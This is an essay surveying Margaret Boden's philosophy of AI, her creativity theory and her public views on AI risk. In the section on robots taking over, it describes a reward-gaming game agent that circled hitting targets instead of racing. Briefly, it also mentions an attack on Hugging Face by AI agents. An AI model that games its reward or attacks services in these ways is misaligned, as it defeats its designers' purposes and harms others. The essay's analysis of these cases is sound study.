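Boden then turned to a reply that Searle had already tried to answer. In this reply, the computer sits inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have some connection with the things they stand for. Searle answered by imagining himself inside the robot's head, where the camera's signals would reach him as more meaningless symbols. Boden thought he was wrong to look for understanding in the brain. Seeing bean sprouts and understanding English, she wrote, "are properties of people, not of brains". Searle plays the part of the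 robot's brain, so his failure to understand the symbols doesn't show that the robot fails to understand them.

Searle answered replies of this type by imagining that he memorised the rule-book, left the room and did all the work in his head. The whole person would then be running the program, and he still would not understand Chinese. Some philosophers respond that a second, Chinese-speaking mind would share his head, but few people will believe that unless they already believe that programs can understand.

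Boden's most original step was the "English reply", which Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Problem Set 04* asks students to explain to a newcomer. In the Chinese room, Searle understands no Chinese, but he does understand the English rule-book. He needs very little English for this. He can do without "restaurant" and "chlorophyll", but he probably needs "find", "compare" and ways to express "if" and "not". This small part of English corresponds to the programming language of a computer that does the same job. So the example does contain some understanding, which is of the program.

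Searle would surely reply that he understands the rule-book because he already has a mind. A processor's instructions switch its circuits without being read. Boden's last step addressed this point. She argued that running a program makes a machine do things, so the program isn't just a text awaiting interpretation. These effects give it what she called a "toehold in semantics", through what its symbols cause and not yet through what they refer to. In her view, learning a language also consists of setting up causal connections, between words and things and between words and the mental procedures that interpret them.

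The toehold is small, since a washing machine's program also has effects and no one credits it with understanding. But Boden gave a good reason to doubt Searle's premise that programs are purely formal. *Weak Strong AI*, a later defence of her reply, claims only that a computer can achieve some cases of understanding by running a program, and these fall far short of understanding Chinese.

### *The Creative Mind*

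Many people who accept that a computer can calculate or play chess still doubt that it could have an original idea. In *The Creative Mind* (1990, second edition 2004), Boden asked how people come up with such ideas. She counted an idea as creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and distinguished two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for "historical") if nobody has had it before. If a schoolgirl works out for herself why the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, her idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Greek geometers worked it out long ago. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, but whether a P-creative idea is H-creative depends on whether someone else had it first. A psychologist who wants to know how minds produce new ideas should therefore study P-creativity.

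The book's central idea is the conceptual space, a structured style of thinking such as tonal music or chess. One can think of it as everything that a set of rules could generate, including things nobody has yet produced, as Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger explain in *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024). Boden used it to distinguish three kinds of creativity.

Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people had not connected before, as when a poet compares sleep to a knitter. Exploratory creativity searches a conceptual space for possibilities that its rules already allow. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the example of move 37 in a 2016 match of the board game Go, a legal move by the program AlphaGo. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the space, so people can have thoughts that were previously, in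 Boden's phrase, "literally inconceivable". Non-Euclidean geometry began this way, when mathematicians gave up Euclid's assumption about parallel lines.

Boden discussed August Kekulé, the German chemist who proposed in 1865 that benzene's six carbon atoms form a ring. Chemists already accepted that a carbon atom makes four bonds and that carbon atoms join in chains. Six carbon atoms can therefore make 24 attachments. An open chain of six has five links, and if all of them are single, each uses two attachments, one at either end. That leaves fourteen attachments for hydrogen, which gives the formula of hexane, but benzene has only six hydrogen atoms.

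A chemist could look for a solution inside the existing space by making some of the chain's links double or triple, and on paper this works. But such a chain should react readily with other substances, and benzene doesn't. The ends of a chain also differ from its middle, so replacing one hydrogen atom with chlorine should give different products depending on which atom is replaced. Chemists who tried this with benzene only ever got one product.

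Kekulé kept the rule that carbon forms four bonds but gave up the assumption that a chain has ends. In a closed chain of six carbon atoms with alternating single and double bonds, the links use eighteen of the atoms' twenty-four attachments. The other six hold one hydrogen atom per carbon, and all positions on the ring are equivalent. This change is an example of transformational creativity. It was small, and because the other rules survived, chemists could understand and test the new structure, then explore a large new space of ring-shaped molecules.

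Kekulé said 25 years later that the idea had come to him while he dozed by the fire and saw a snake seize its own tail. Boden's explanation does not depend on whether the story is true. A snake might suggest a ring to anyone, but only someone who knew the rules of the old space could see that a ring solved the problem.

### Which kind is AARON?

The painter Harold Cohen worked for more than forty years on AARON, a program that made drawings. The versions that interested Boden most drew people among plants, using rules about how limbs join the body, how a figure keeps its balance and how nearer things hide those behind them. Cohen did not plan the individual drawings and could not predict them.

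AARON shows exploratory creativity. It produced many pictures within a style, and many people thought they were worth looking at. But it could not draw a one-armed acrobat, because its rules for a body included two arms. Its style changed only when Cohen changed it. A program capable of transformational creativity would need to alter its own rules and evaluate whether the results were any good. Boden considered evaluation the harder requirement.

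### Exploring or transforming?

The obvious objection is that "conceptual space" is too vague to support these verdicts. Kekulé transformed the space if it is "open-chain molecules", but he was only exploring it if it is "arrangements of atoms with the right number of bonds", because that space already included the ring. Almost any transformation will look like exploration if the space is defined more broadly. Blay Whitby, her former student, praised the theory as clear and testable, but a theory isn't testable if two careful people can classify the same idea differently without either making a mistake.

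*Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) points out that bias, as well as rules, can limit a search. A biased search can keep returning to some regions and in practice never visit others, even though no rule forbids them. It is unclear whether someone who overcomes such a bias has explored the space or transformed it.

The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins gave the theory a formal version in 2006, which Graeme Ritchie later simplified. It describes a creative system by the range of concepts it can represent, $P$, and three further parts:

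- $N$ scores how well each concept fits the rules, from 0 to 1.
- $V$ scores how valuable each concept is.
- $Q$ is the search strategy, which takes the system from the concepts it has to the next ones.

The conceptual space is the set of concepts that fit the rules well enough, $C = \{c \in P : N(c) > \alpha\}$, where $\alpha$ is a chosen threshold. Exploratory creativity uses $Q$ to find new and valuable members of $C$. Transformational creativity is the same process one level up, where the system searches a space of possible rules, values and strategies, represented as triples $(N, V, Q)$, rather than a space of molecules or drawings.

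This removes the apparent contradiction about Kekulé. He was transforming the space of molecules and exploring the space of rules for molecules, and both descriptions are correct because they apply at different levels. Once someone has written down $N$, whether an idea falls inside the space is no longer a matter of taste. Wiggins also accounted for the biased search by separating changes to the rules from changes to the search strategy. He described a failure he called conceptual uninspiration, in which the space contains nothing of value. A chemist who tried to explain benzene with open chains alone was in roughly this position, and further exploring would not have helped.

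It also makes transformation less mysterious. If transformation is a kind of search, a program can attempt it as long as its rules are stored in a form it can edit. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) applies this idea to language models, with separate procedures for combining ideas, searching under fixed rules, and changing the rules that decide which solutions are allowed.

Wiggins made Boden's distinction exact for any stated set of rules, but he left open which set to state, and someone still has to write down $N$. One can read AARON's rules in its code, but there is no agreed list for a painter or for a neural network that has learned from billions of examples. Lahikainen and colleagues met this difficulty when they tried to apply Wiggins's scheme to a standard mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to earn rewards. They found eleven possible ways of matching the two and examined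 three that allowed different kinds of creativity.

### Testing language models

Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, used Boden's categories to measure the originality of AI agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly plans, writes and runs code. They gave the agents ten past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. One task was to recognise diseases in photographs of cassava leaves. They ran both OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller open model Qwen3-32B eight times on each task, with up to ten complete attempts per run.

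To measure P-creativity, three trained annotators compared 300 attempts with earlier ones in the same run and scored them from 0 (routine) to 4 (transformational). The annotators agreed well with one another, and GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.73, so the researchers used GPT-5 to score the remaining attempts. To measure H-creativity, the researchers found the most similar human solutions among the 877 to 3,747 published for each competition, and GPT-5 scored how much the new solution differed from them, again from 0 to 4.

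| Source of the solutions | Average H-creativity |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.84 |
| Human gold medallists | 0.74 |
| Human silver medallists | 0.52 |
| Human bronze medallists | 0.29 |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |

GPT-5's solutions were almost twice as novel as those of the gold medallists, but only 17 of its 80 runs did well enough for any medal. Among the human medallists, the more successful solutions were also more novel. The last row of the table, where code written for the wrong problem scores highest of all, helps to explain the difference. The measure captures only novelty, while Boden held that creativity also requires value. In one run on the cassava task, GPT-5 found a highly original approach by its fourth attempt, then spent the remaining six refining it without improving accuracy.

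The annotators' scale departs slightly from Boden by ranking the three kinds of creativity, with combination at 1, exploration at 2 and transformation at 4. Boden did consider transformation the most striking, but a brilliant combination can be worth more than a dull transformation. In *CreativeBench*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) kept the kinds separate and found that, in tests of code writing, larger models were much better at combining ideas, but size brought diminishing returns in exploration. A single scale would have hidden this difference.

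The medal rate is for models from 2025, and later models have done much better. Bhushan and colleagues mention OpenAI's announcement in August 2026 that an internal model had made substantial progress on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Those results are H-creative, and mathematicians readily see their value. Whether any of them is transformational depends on which rules we think mathematicians were following.

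*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) makes the broader criticism that Boden built her categories around a human creator and that they no longer fit AI. But Lahikainen and colleagues chose her theory because, unlike most of its rivals, it doesn't assume human faculties such as attention or unconscious thought. The critics have a stronger case when they ask about surprise, because a person can be astonished by her own idea, but it isn't clear what would count as a language model's surprise at its output.

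### *Mind as Machine* and the quarrel with Chomsky

Boden's largest book, *Mind as Machine* (2006), is a two-volume, 1,631-page history of cognitive science, from ancient automata to artificial life. She wanted to show the field as one enterprise, so alongside AI she gave chapters to linguistics, neuroscience, and anthropology, which she called the field's missing discipline. Pasha Parpia, who commented on drafts, recalled that she meant the book to be read as a single work and used cross-references to connect its parts. She also checked details with knowledgeable people, including Whitby. The review *Margaret A. Boden, mind as machine* (2008) called the book the "crowning achievement" of her career.

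The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued since the 1950s that children can learn language only because they are born with a capacity for it. He called the theory of this capacity universal grammar. Boden gave linguistics about 110 pages of *Mind as Machine*. She credited Chomsky with great influence but described his followers as an intolerant orthodoxy and his theories as largely superseded. In *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, Chomsky (2007) replied that virtually every reference to him was "fanciful".

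Some of Chomsky's complaints concern checkable facts. Boden had repeated the charge that his school studied little but English. He answered that his first work was on Hebrew, that the first large grammar from his programme at MIT was of Hidatsa, a Native American language, and that the programme's first doctoral thesis was largely on Turkish. Boden had also written that his followers shut out dissenters. Chomsky replied that the one dissenter she cited had been a full professor in his department throughout.

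He also accused her of a technical mistake. Boden had cited a proof that transformational grammars, the type he introduced, are as powerful as a universal computer and can therefore generate any language. If so, we can learn nothing from them about human language in particular. Chomsky replied that the proof concerns only which strings of words a grammar produces, whereas linguists care about the structures it assigns to them. For example, "old men and women" is one string with two structures, depending on whether the women are old. The proof therefore doesn't settle whether we can learn anything about human language from transformational grammars.

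Boden and Chomsky disagreed about universal grammar partly because they meant different things by it. Boden doubted that it existed. Chomsky used the term for the theory of whatever genetic endowment lets a child but not a kitten learn to talk, so to him her doubt amounted to believing in a miracle. But the sceptics she cited accepted that there is such an endowment, and suspected that it consists of abilities that evolved for other purposes. Chomsky's definition allows for that possibility and does not show that it is false.

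Boden replied to all three reviewers in the symposium in *Odd man out* (2008). She wrote that Paul Thagard and Jerry Feldman had engaged with the book seriously, but that Chomsky's piece was unscholarly, defamatory and bound to mislead readers about the book's tone and content. His complaint about tone had some basis, since her section headings include "Transformations trounced" and "Linguistics eclipsed". His examples of errors in content are specific enough that nobody should rely on her account of his school without checking it. But he declined to judge the other sixteen chapters of the two volumes.

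### Artists and roboticists

Boden's work on creativity also led her to collaborate with artists. She had met the computer artist Ernest Edmonds in 1976, but got to know him properly in 1991, at a workshop on AI and creativity in a Queensland rainforest. They later wrote *From Fingers to Digits* (2019), a book on computer art whose title was her idea. According to Edmonds, she used computer art to raise new questions in the philosophy of art, and she questioned the artists bluntly about how they worked. When Harold Cohen said he liked his software to be elegant, she asked why he "bothered to clean it up". She did not think viewers needed to understand the program to appreciate the result. She wrote that the best instruction for them was "Enjoy!", as cheerful waiters say in cheap bistros.

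She also supervised the doctorate of Paul Hodgson, a saxophonist who wrote programs that generated jazz. Roboticists at Sussex named an experimental robot "Maggie" and made it purple.

In the mid-2000s the artist Paul Brown brought Boden, Edmonds and Husbands together for a project on whether a mechanical process could produce an artwork with no discernible trace of the person who designed the process. AARON could not, since its rules were Cohen's. Husbands's evolutionary methods looked more promising, because nobody writes the rules of a controller that evolves from random beginnings. But the researcher still chooses the test that decides which controllers survive, so the result still reflects the researcher's taste. Husbands remembered Boden gently leading the group's early discussions, her grin growing broader as the talk became more animated.

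## Public views on AI, advisory work and later years

By the mid-2010s, journalists and politicians wanted Boden to tell them whether machines would soon outdo people at everything. Interest in AI had revived with deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on very large amounts of data. Her answers hardly varied between 2015 and 2018. She said that human-level AI was possible in principle but might never come, that the singularity was nonsense, and that robots would not take over. She thought the real dangers were lost jobs, new weapons and machines that replace human carers. She had a separate argument for each claim, and by December 2026 some had held up much better than others.

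### Human-level AI

In March 2015 Boden told Macfarlane that she saw no reason in principle why a computational system could not achieve all the results that people do, including in motivation, emotion and personality. In Oxford University Press's *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness* (2016), she answered the question of whether AI could surpass human intelligence with "In principle, probably", reasoning that there is nothing magical about the mind or brain.

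Her doubts were practical. She thought a flexible, general intelligence would be much harder to build than the field's founders had imagined, and she would not be surprised if it never happened. The AI of 2015 was narrow. Her example was programs that translate official documents between the European Union's 24 languages. They used statistics to match new text against a huge store of old translations, without analysing the grammar, and could do nothing else.

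This is too cautious to count as a forecast, but her evidence for it can be checked. She said that computer vision could match faces better than people can, yet couldn't tell a dog from a cat. The published interview is an edited summary, so she may have put it more carefully, but the remark as published was already out of date. In a Kaggle competition that ended in early 2014, the winning program sorted photographs of dogs and cats with almost 99% accuracy.

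AI is also much less narrow now. A single language model can translate a document, write a program and answer questions about a photograph.

Conversation was the ability Boden was surest machines would never have. In 2018 she told Bealing that it was "sheer fantasy" to think a machine could ever talk in a rich and subtle way about matters of human interest with an intelligent, educated person. She knew that many of her colleagues in AI thought she was "nuts" to doubt that machines would surpass people at everything. Her forecast failed within about five years. By 2023 anyone could discuss a novel or a moral dilemma with a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which would follow the discussion and answer objections, though people can still argue about how subtle the replies are.

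Boden could argue that language programs still don't understand what they are saying. In autumn 2018 she told the British Academy Review that they relied on canned phrases or on statistics about which words tend to appear together. As a test, she used David Beckham's 1996 goal from inside his own half. A program would have to recognise what was special about the goal and find words that did it justice, and she thought no system could do either.

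Fluent commentary on the goal would not prove that a program understood football. But in her reply to Searle, Boden argued that understanding language consists of causal connections between words, things and the procedures that interpret the words. Today's models have far richer connections of this kind than the programs she was describing, and many process images as well as text. By her standard, it is harder now than in 2018 to deny that models understand anything. The view that no performance could count as evidence of understanding is closer to Searle's position than to hers.

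### The singularity

The singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and then rapidly improve themselves. Some believers expected it before the middle of the century. Boden told Macfarlane that this was nonsense, and Physics World's *An artificial threat*, a review of her 2016 book, summarises her view that the singularity is possible in theory but will effectively never happen in practice.

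She complained that believers thought arithmetically. Calum Chace, who writes about the future of AI, supplied an example when he and Boden gave evidence to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, an informal group of British MPs and peers. According to APPG AI's *Inequality, Education, Skills, and Jobs* (2017), Chace said that if computers double in power every 18 months, they will be 128 times as powerful in 10 years, 8,000 times in 20 years and a million times in 30 years. He admitted that more power does not necessarily mean smarter machines.

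Boden thought the gap between computing power and intelligence was enormous, and illustrated it with Macbeth's line about sleep "that knits up the ravelled sleeve of care". To understand it, a reader has to know that knitting can make loose thread whole and that worry can leave a person feeling frayed. The reader also has to ignore almost everything else they know about sleep, sleeves and wool. People make such judgements of relevance all the time, but nobody knew how to write them as rules for a machine.

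Nobody had to, because language models learned to pick out what is relevant from huge quantities of text, and they can explain Macbeth's line well. The growth in computing power that Boden dismissed did much to make this possible, though better designs and more data also mattered.

Her argument also had a gap from the start. To improve itself, a machine needs to be good at AI research, which might not require any feeling for Shakespeare. A program that wrote better code and chose better experiments could speed up work on its successor even if it read poetry badly. Boden's main reason for calling the singularity nonsense therefore no longer holds, although the singularity is still only a prediction and progress could stall for other reasons, such as a shortage of chips or data.

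### Would robots want to take over?

Boden told the British Academy Review that robots won't take over because they will not be intelligent enough and won't want to. The first reason depends on the forecasts above. She developed the second in a lecture in Cambridge in June 2018, which Aeon magazine published in shortened form as *Robot says: Whatever*. *Robot says: Whatever* opens with a Henry James story about a man who discovers, too late, that nobody has ever really mattered to him. She wrote that he is unlike other people in this respect, but just like an AI system.

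Her argument starts from biology. An animal must find food, warmth and shelter or die, and hormones and other bodily mechanisms drive it to look for them. Human beings also have complicated plans and ambitions, but they too have needs, and they feel satisfied or frustrated by how things turn out. A computer has no such needs. People give it its goals, and it feels nothing when it reaches them or fails. She called these goals "empty of feeling", as Rosenwald (2025) recalled in *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88*.

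This does not contradict what she had told Macfarlane about motivation, because she had said only that a computer might achieve the same results. A program with nothing at stake could rank its goals, drop one for a more urgent one, and return to it later.

The psychiatrist David Silbersweig accepted the contrast for present machines. In the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, he replied that a sufficiently complex system might one day have some form of subjective experience, although this would be hard to verify. Conscious Entities' *Meh bots* (2018) also questions whether only people can have real motives. Boden's argument relied partly on social life, but according to the piece, a child who somehow grew up alone would still want things, and computers can interact with one another and with us.

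*Meh bots* makes the more damaging point that machines could cause harm even if they never want anything. A self-driving car with the goal of avoiding collisions might force everyone else off the road, and it would not need to care about the goal or the other drivers to do so. Immediately after saying that robots would not turn round and want things we don't want, Boden herself added that they might find solutions to our problems "which don't suit us". She did not pursue the thought in that interview, although it is the most important part of her answer.

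Programs had already behaved in this way. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. The researchers rewarded it for its score, which players raise by hitting targets along the course, and assumed it would learn to race. Instead, it circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored higher on average than human players.

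The case is compatible with Boden's view that computers don't care, since the program was pursuing a goal that people had given it and nobody supposes it felt ambition or resentment. A boat going round in circles is also very far from a takeover. But Boden had argued that computers' lack of wants was reassuring, and this program defeated its designers' purpose without wanting anything. Indifference may even make matters worse, because a system that doesn't care about anything has no reluctance to hold it back.

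Inman Harvey, a Sussex pioneer of evolutionary robotics, later defended her position. He argued that engineers have mostly built AI as tools, without motivations of their own, and that any blame for the risks belongs only to human users (Harvey, 2024). He may be right about blame, but that doesn't mean the people responsible will be able to stop what they have started.

### Could a machine be conscious?

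Boden refused to predict whether machines would be conscious. She told Macfarlane that functional consciousness covers abilities such as weighing up many examples before making a decision, and that a machine could have these. Phenomenal consciousness is the felt quality of an experience, such as the redness of red or the feeling of warmth. Boden thought most people were kidding themselves in believing they understood this better than anything else, because philosophers had tried for years to clarify the concept and still disagreed about it. She therefore had no patience with the idea that a superintelligent machine would automatically be conscious. She thought nobody could know whether that was true or false.

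Her account of the mind might have led her to a firmer answer. She described the mind as a set of interlocking "virtual machines" that the brain implements. A virtual machine is an information-processing system, such as a word processor, that can run on different hardware. If that is all a mind is, a computer that ran the same virtual machines should have whatever experiences we have. Ball sets out this reasoning in *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn't conscious* and contrasts it with the view of Anil Seth, who studied in Boden's School. Seth, whose essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* won the 2025 Berggruen Prize Essay Competition, thinks that the brain's physical material matters, and that it may be impossible to separate what brains do from what they are.

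Boden's refusal to choose is reasonable, but it weakens her case about robots. If nobody knows whether a computer could have feelings, nobody knows that every future computer will pursue its goals without feeling. To rule out computers with feelings, she would have needed to show that only a living body with needs can feel. That is close to Seth's position, and a stronger claim than she was willing to make in 2015.

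### Jobs, weapons and companions

Boden told Macfarlane that there was already plenty to fear in AI, and that the panic over the singularity had at least made researchers think about the dangers. She had been thinking about them for decades, and Mike Sharples, who joined Sussex in the 1980s, recalled for the Cognitive Science Society her pioneering seminars on the social implications of AI.

She expected AI to create new jobs, as cars had created work for mechanics when they replaced horses. Few people had heard of data scientists five years earlier, she said, and now employers couldn't find enough of them. But she told Bealing that AI would create fewer jobs than it eliminated, and that the new ones would go to well-educated people. She wasn't convinced that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would solve the problem. She thought it was unclear who would pay for it if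 a few rich companies avoided their taxes, or how people without work would lead satisfying lives.

The historical evidence counts against Boden's pessimism about the number of jobs. According to APPG AI, British productivity rose by about 1.1% a year from 1750 to the late twentieth century and real wages by 0.9%, while the share of the population in work showed no lasting fall. Machines made goods cheaper, people spent the savings on other things, and new industries hired the workers. Boden's pessimism requires AI to break this pattern, which it could do if it learns the new jobs as quickly as people do. Chace argued this to the parliamentary group, citing American horses, whose number fell from 21.5 million in 1915 to about 2 million after machines took over their work.

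Boden thought the great powers might show the same restraint with AI weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union had shown with nuclear weapons. She worried more about other states, armed groups and individuals. The nuclear comparison is probably too optimistic, because a program can be copied without the rare materials that a bomb needs.

She felt most strongly about machine companions for people who need care. She did not object to a robot that played music or entertained someone, but she told Bealing that a robot meant to have emotionally sensible conversations was "a terrible betrayal of someone's human dignity". Velcro City's *Cold equations in the care vacuum* records that she cited the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who in 1976 called it obscene to substitute a computer for a human function that involves respect, understanding and love.

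The usual defence of talking machines as companions is that the alternative may be no company at all. Boden replied that leaving people alone is also terrible, but no worse than giving them a machine. Some lonely people would disagree, and respect for their dignity presumably includes letting them decide. Her argument is stronger against care home managers, because a manager who can buy a talking machine has less reason to pay for a person, and the residents may never get the choice.

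### Rules for the people who make robots

In September 2010 two British research councils, one for engineering and one for the arts and humanities, brought experts together at a workshop chaired by Vivienne Parry to discuss how robots should fit into society. The group drafted five rules, which appeared online in 2011 and in a journal as Boden, Bryson and colleagues' *Principles of robotics* (2017). The fourteen authors are listed alphabetically, so Boden's position as first author does not show that she led the work.

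The group began with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots not to harm people and to obey orders. They rejected these as unworkable, since a robot can't know all the ways a person might come to harm. They also thought that, because robots are tools, rules should bind the people who design, sell and use them rather than the robots themselves.

Their second rule therefore states that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. The fifth requires that people be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The group considered two models for this, cars, which have a registered keeper in Britain, and cats and dogs. They preferred cars because someone injured by a robot may want compensation. The fourth rule forbids designers to use the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users. For example, a manufacturer could exploit the owner of a robot pet by saying that it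 "needs" an expensive upgrade.

Boden and colleagues found the fourth rule the hardest to word. They considered the comfort that robot toys could give one of the great promises of robotics, provided that owners could always find out what the machine really was. Boden later objected even to robot companions openly presented as machines, because they would still be taking a person's place.

Under the first rule, nobody should design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, "except in the interests of national security". Because of this exception, the rule doesn't cover most of the military AI that worried Boden in 2018. A British standard on the ethical design of robots incorporated the rules in 2016.

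The second and fifth rules don't settle which human is to blame in a particular case. In 2018 Boden asked who should answer for a death caused by a driverless car, and listed the manufacturer, the programmers (who might be dead), the designers, the retailer and the user. The same question arose after the attack on Hugging Face. As the rules would suggest, California sued OpenAI rather than the agents, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

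### Parliament and Cambridge

Boden became an adviser to the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, probably in 2017, the year it began. Such groups have no official status in Parliament, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, so this did not make her a government adviser. On 16 October 2017 she was the first of eight witnesses at the group's meeting on inequality and jobs. She recommended changing education at every age, from primary school onwards, to teach people what AI can and can't do. She also wanted retraining for teachers and specialist courses in data management.

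She also advised two research centres in Cambridge. One was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to human survival, including AI. Huw Price, one of its founders, explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Playing with technological dominoes* that the centre had chosen highly respected advisers to counter any impression that its subject was flaky. Boden suited that purpose as a prominent sceptic who thought the singularity was nonsense, and she agreed that AI had dangers that deserved study.

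The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence named a lecture series after Boden. She gave the first lecture on 5 June 2018, and it became her Aeon essay on robots that don't care.

### Last books and commemorations

Boden's *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016) brought these arguments together for general readers. It covers the search for general intelligence, language, creativity, emotion, neural networks and robots, and ends with the singularity. Oxford University Press reissued it in 2018 in a pocket-sized series as *Artificial Intelligence: A Very Short Introduction*. According to its reading list, which Hindawi reproduces, *Mind as Machine* had covered every topic except deep learning and the singularity at greater length. Deep learning, the newest technical subject in the book, overtook her forecasts about vision and conversation.

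In her last years Boden moved to a care home in Brighton. Colleagues met her on Zoom every Thursday for several years, and her former student Blay Whitby came for film afternoons. She died in her sleep on 18 July 2025, aged 88.

Sussex commemorated her twice the following year. On 29 April 2026 Lourdes Agapito of University College London gave the university's Margaret Boden Annual Lecture, which is separate from the Cambridge series. *Margaret Boden Annual Lecture in Interdisciplinary AI* (Kossowska, 2026) gives Agapito's subject as how computers learn to see the world in three dimensions. The Centre for Cognitive Science arranged a day of talks for 30 June, with a link to a conference on computational creativity in Portugal. The University of Sussex programme included Ernest Edmonds on creativity, Dustin Stokes on whether Boden's ideas apply to generative AI, and a panel on her legacy with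 Andy Clark, Anil Seth and Joanna Bryson, one of Boden's co-authors on the robotics rules.
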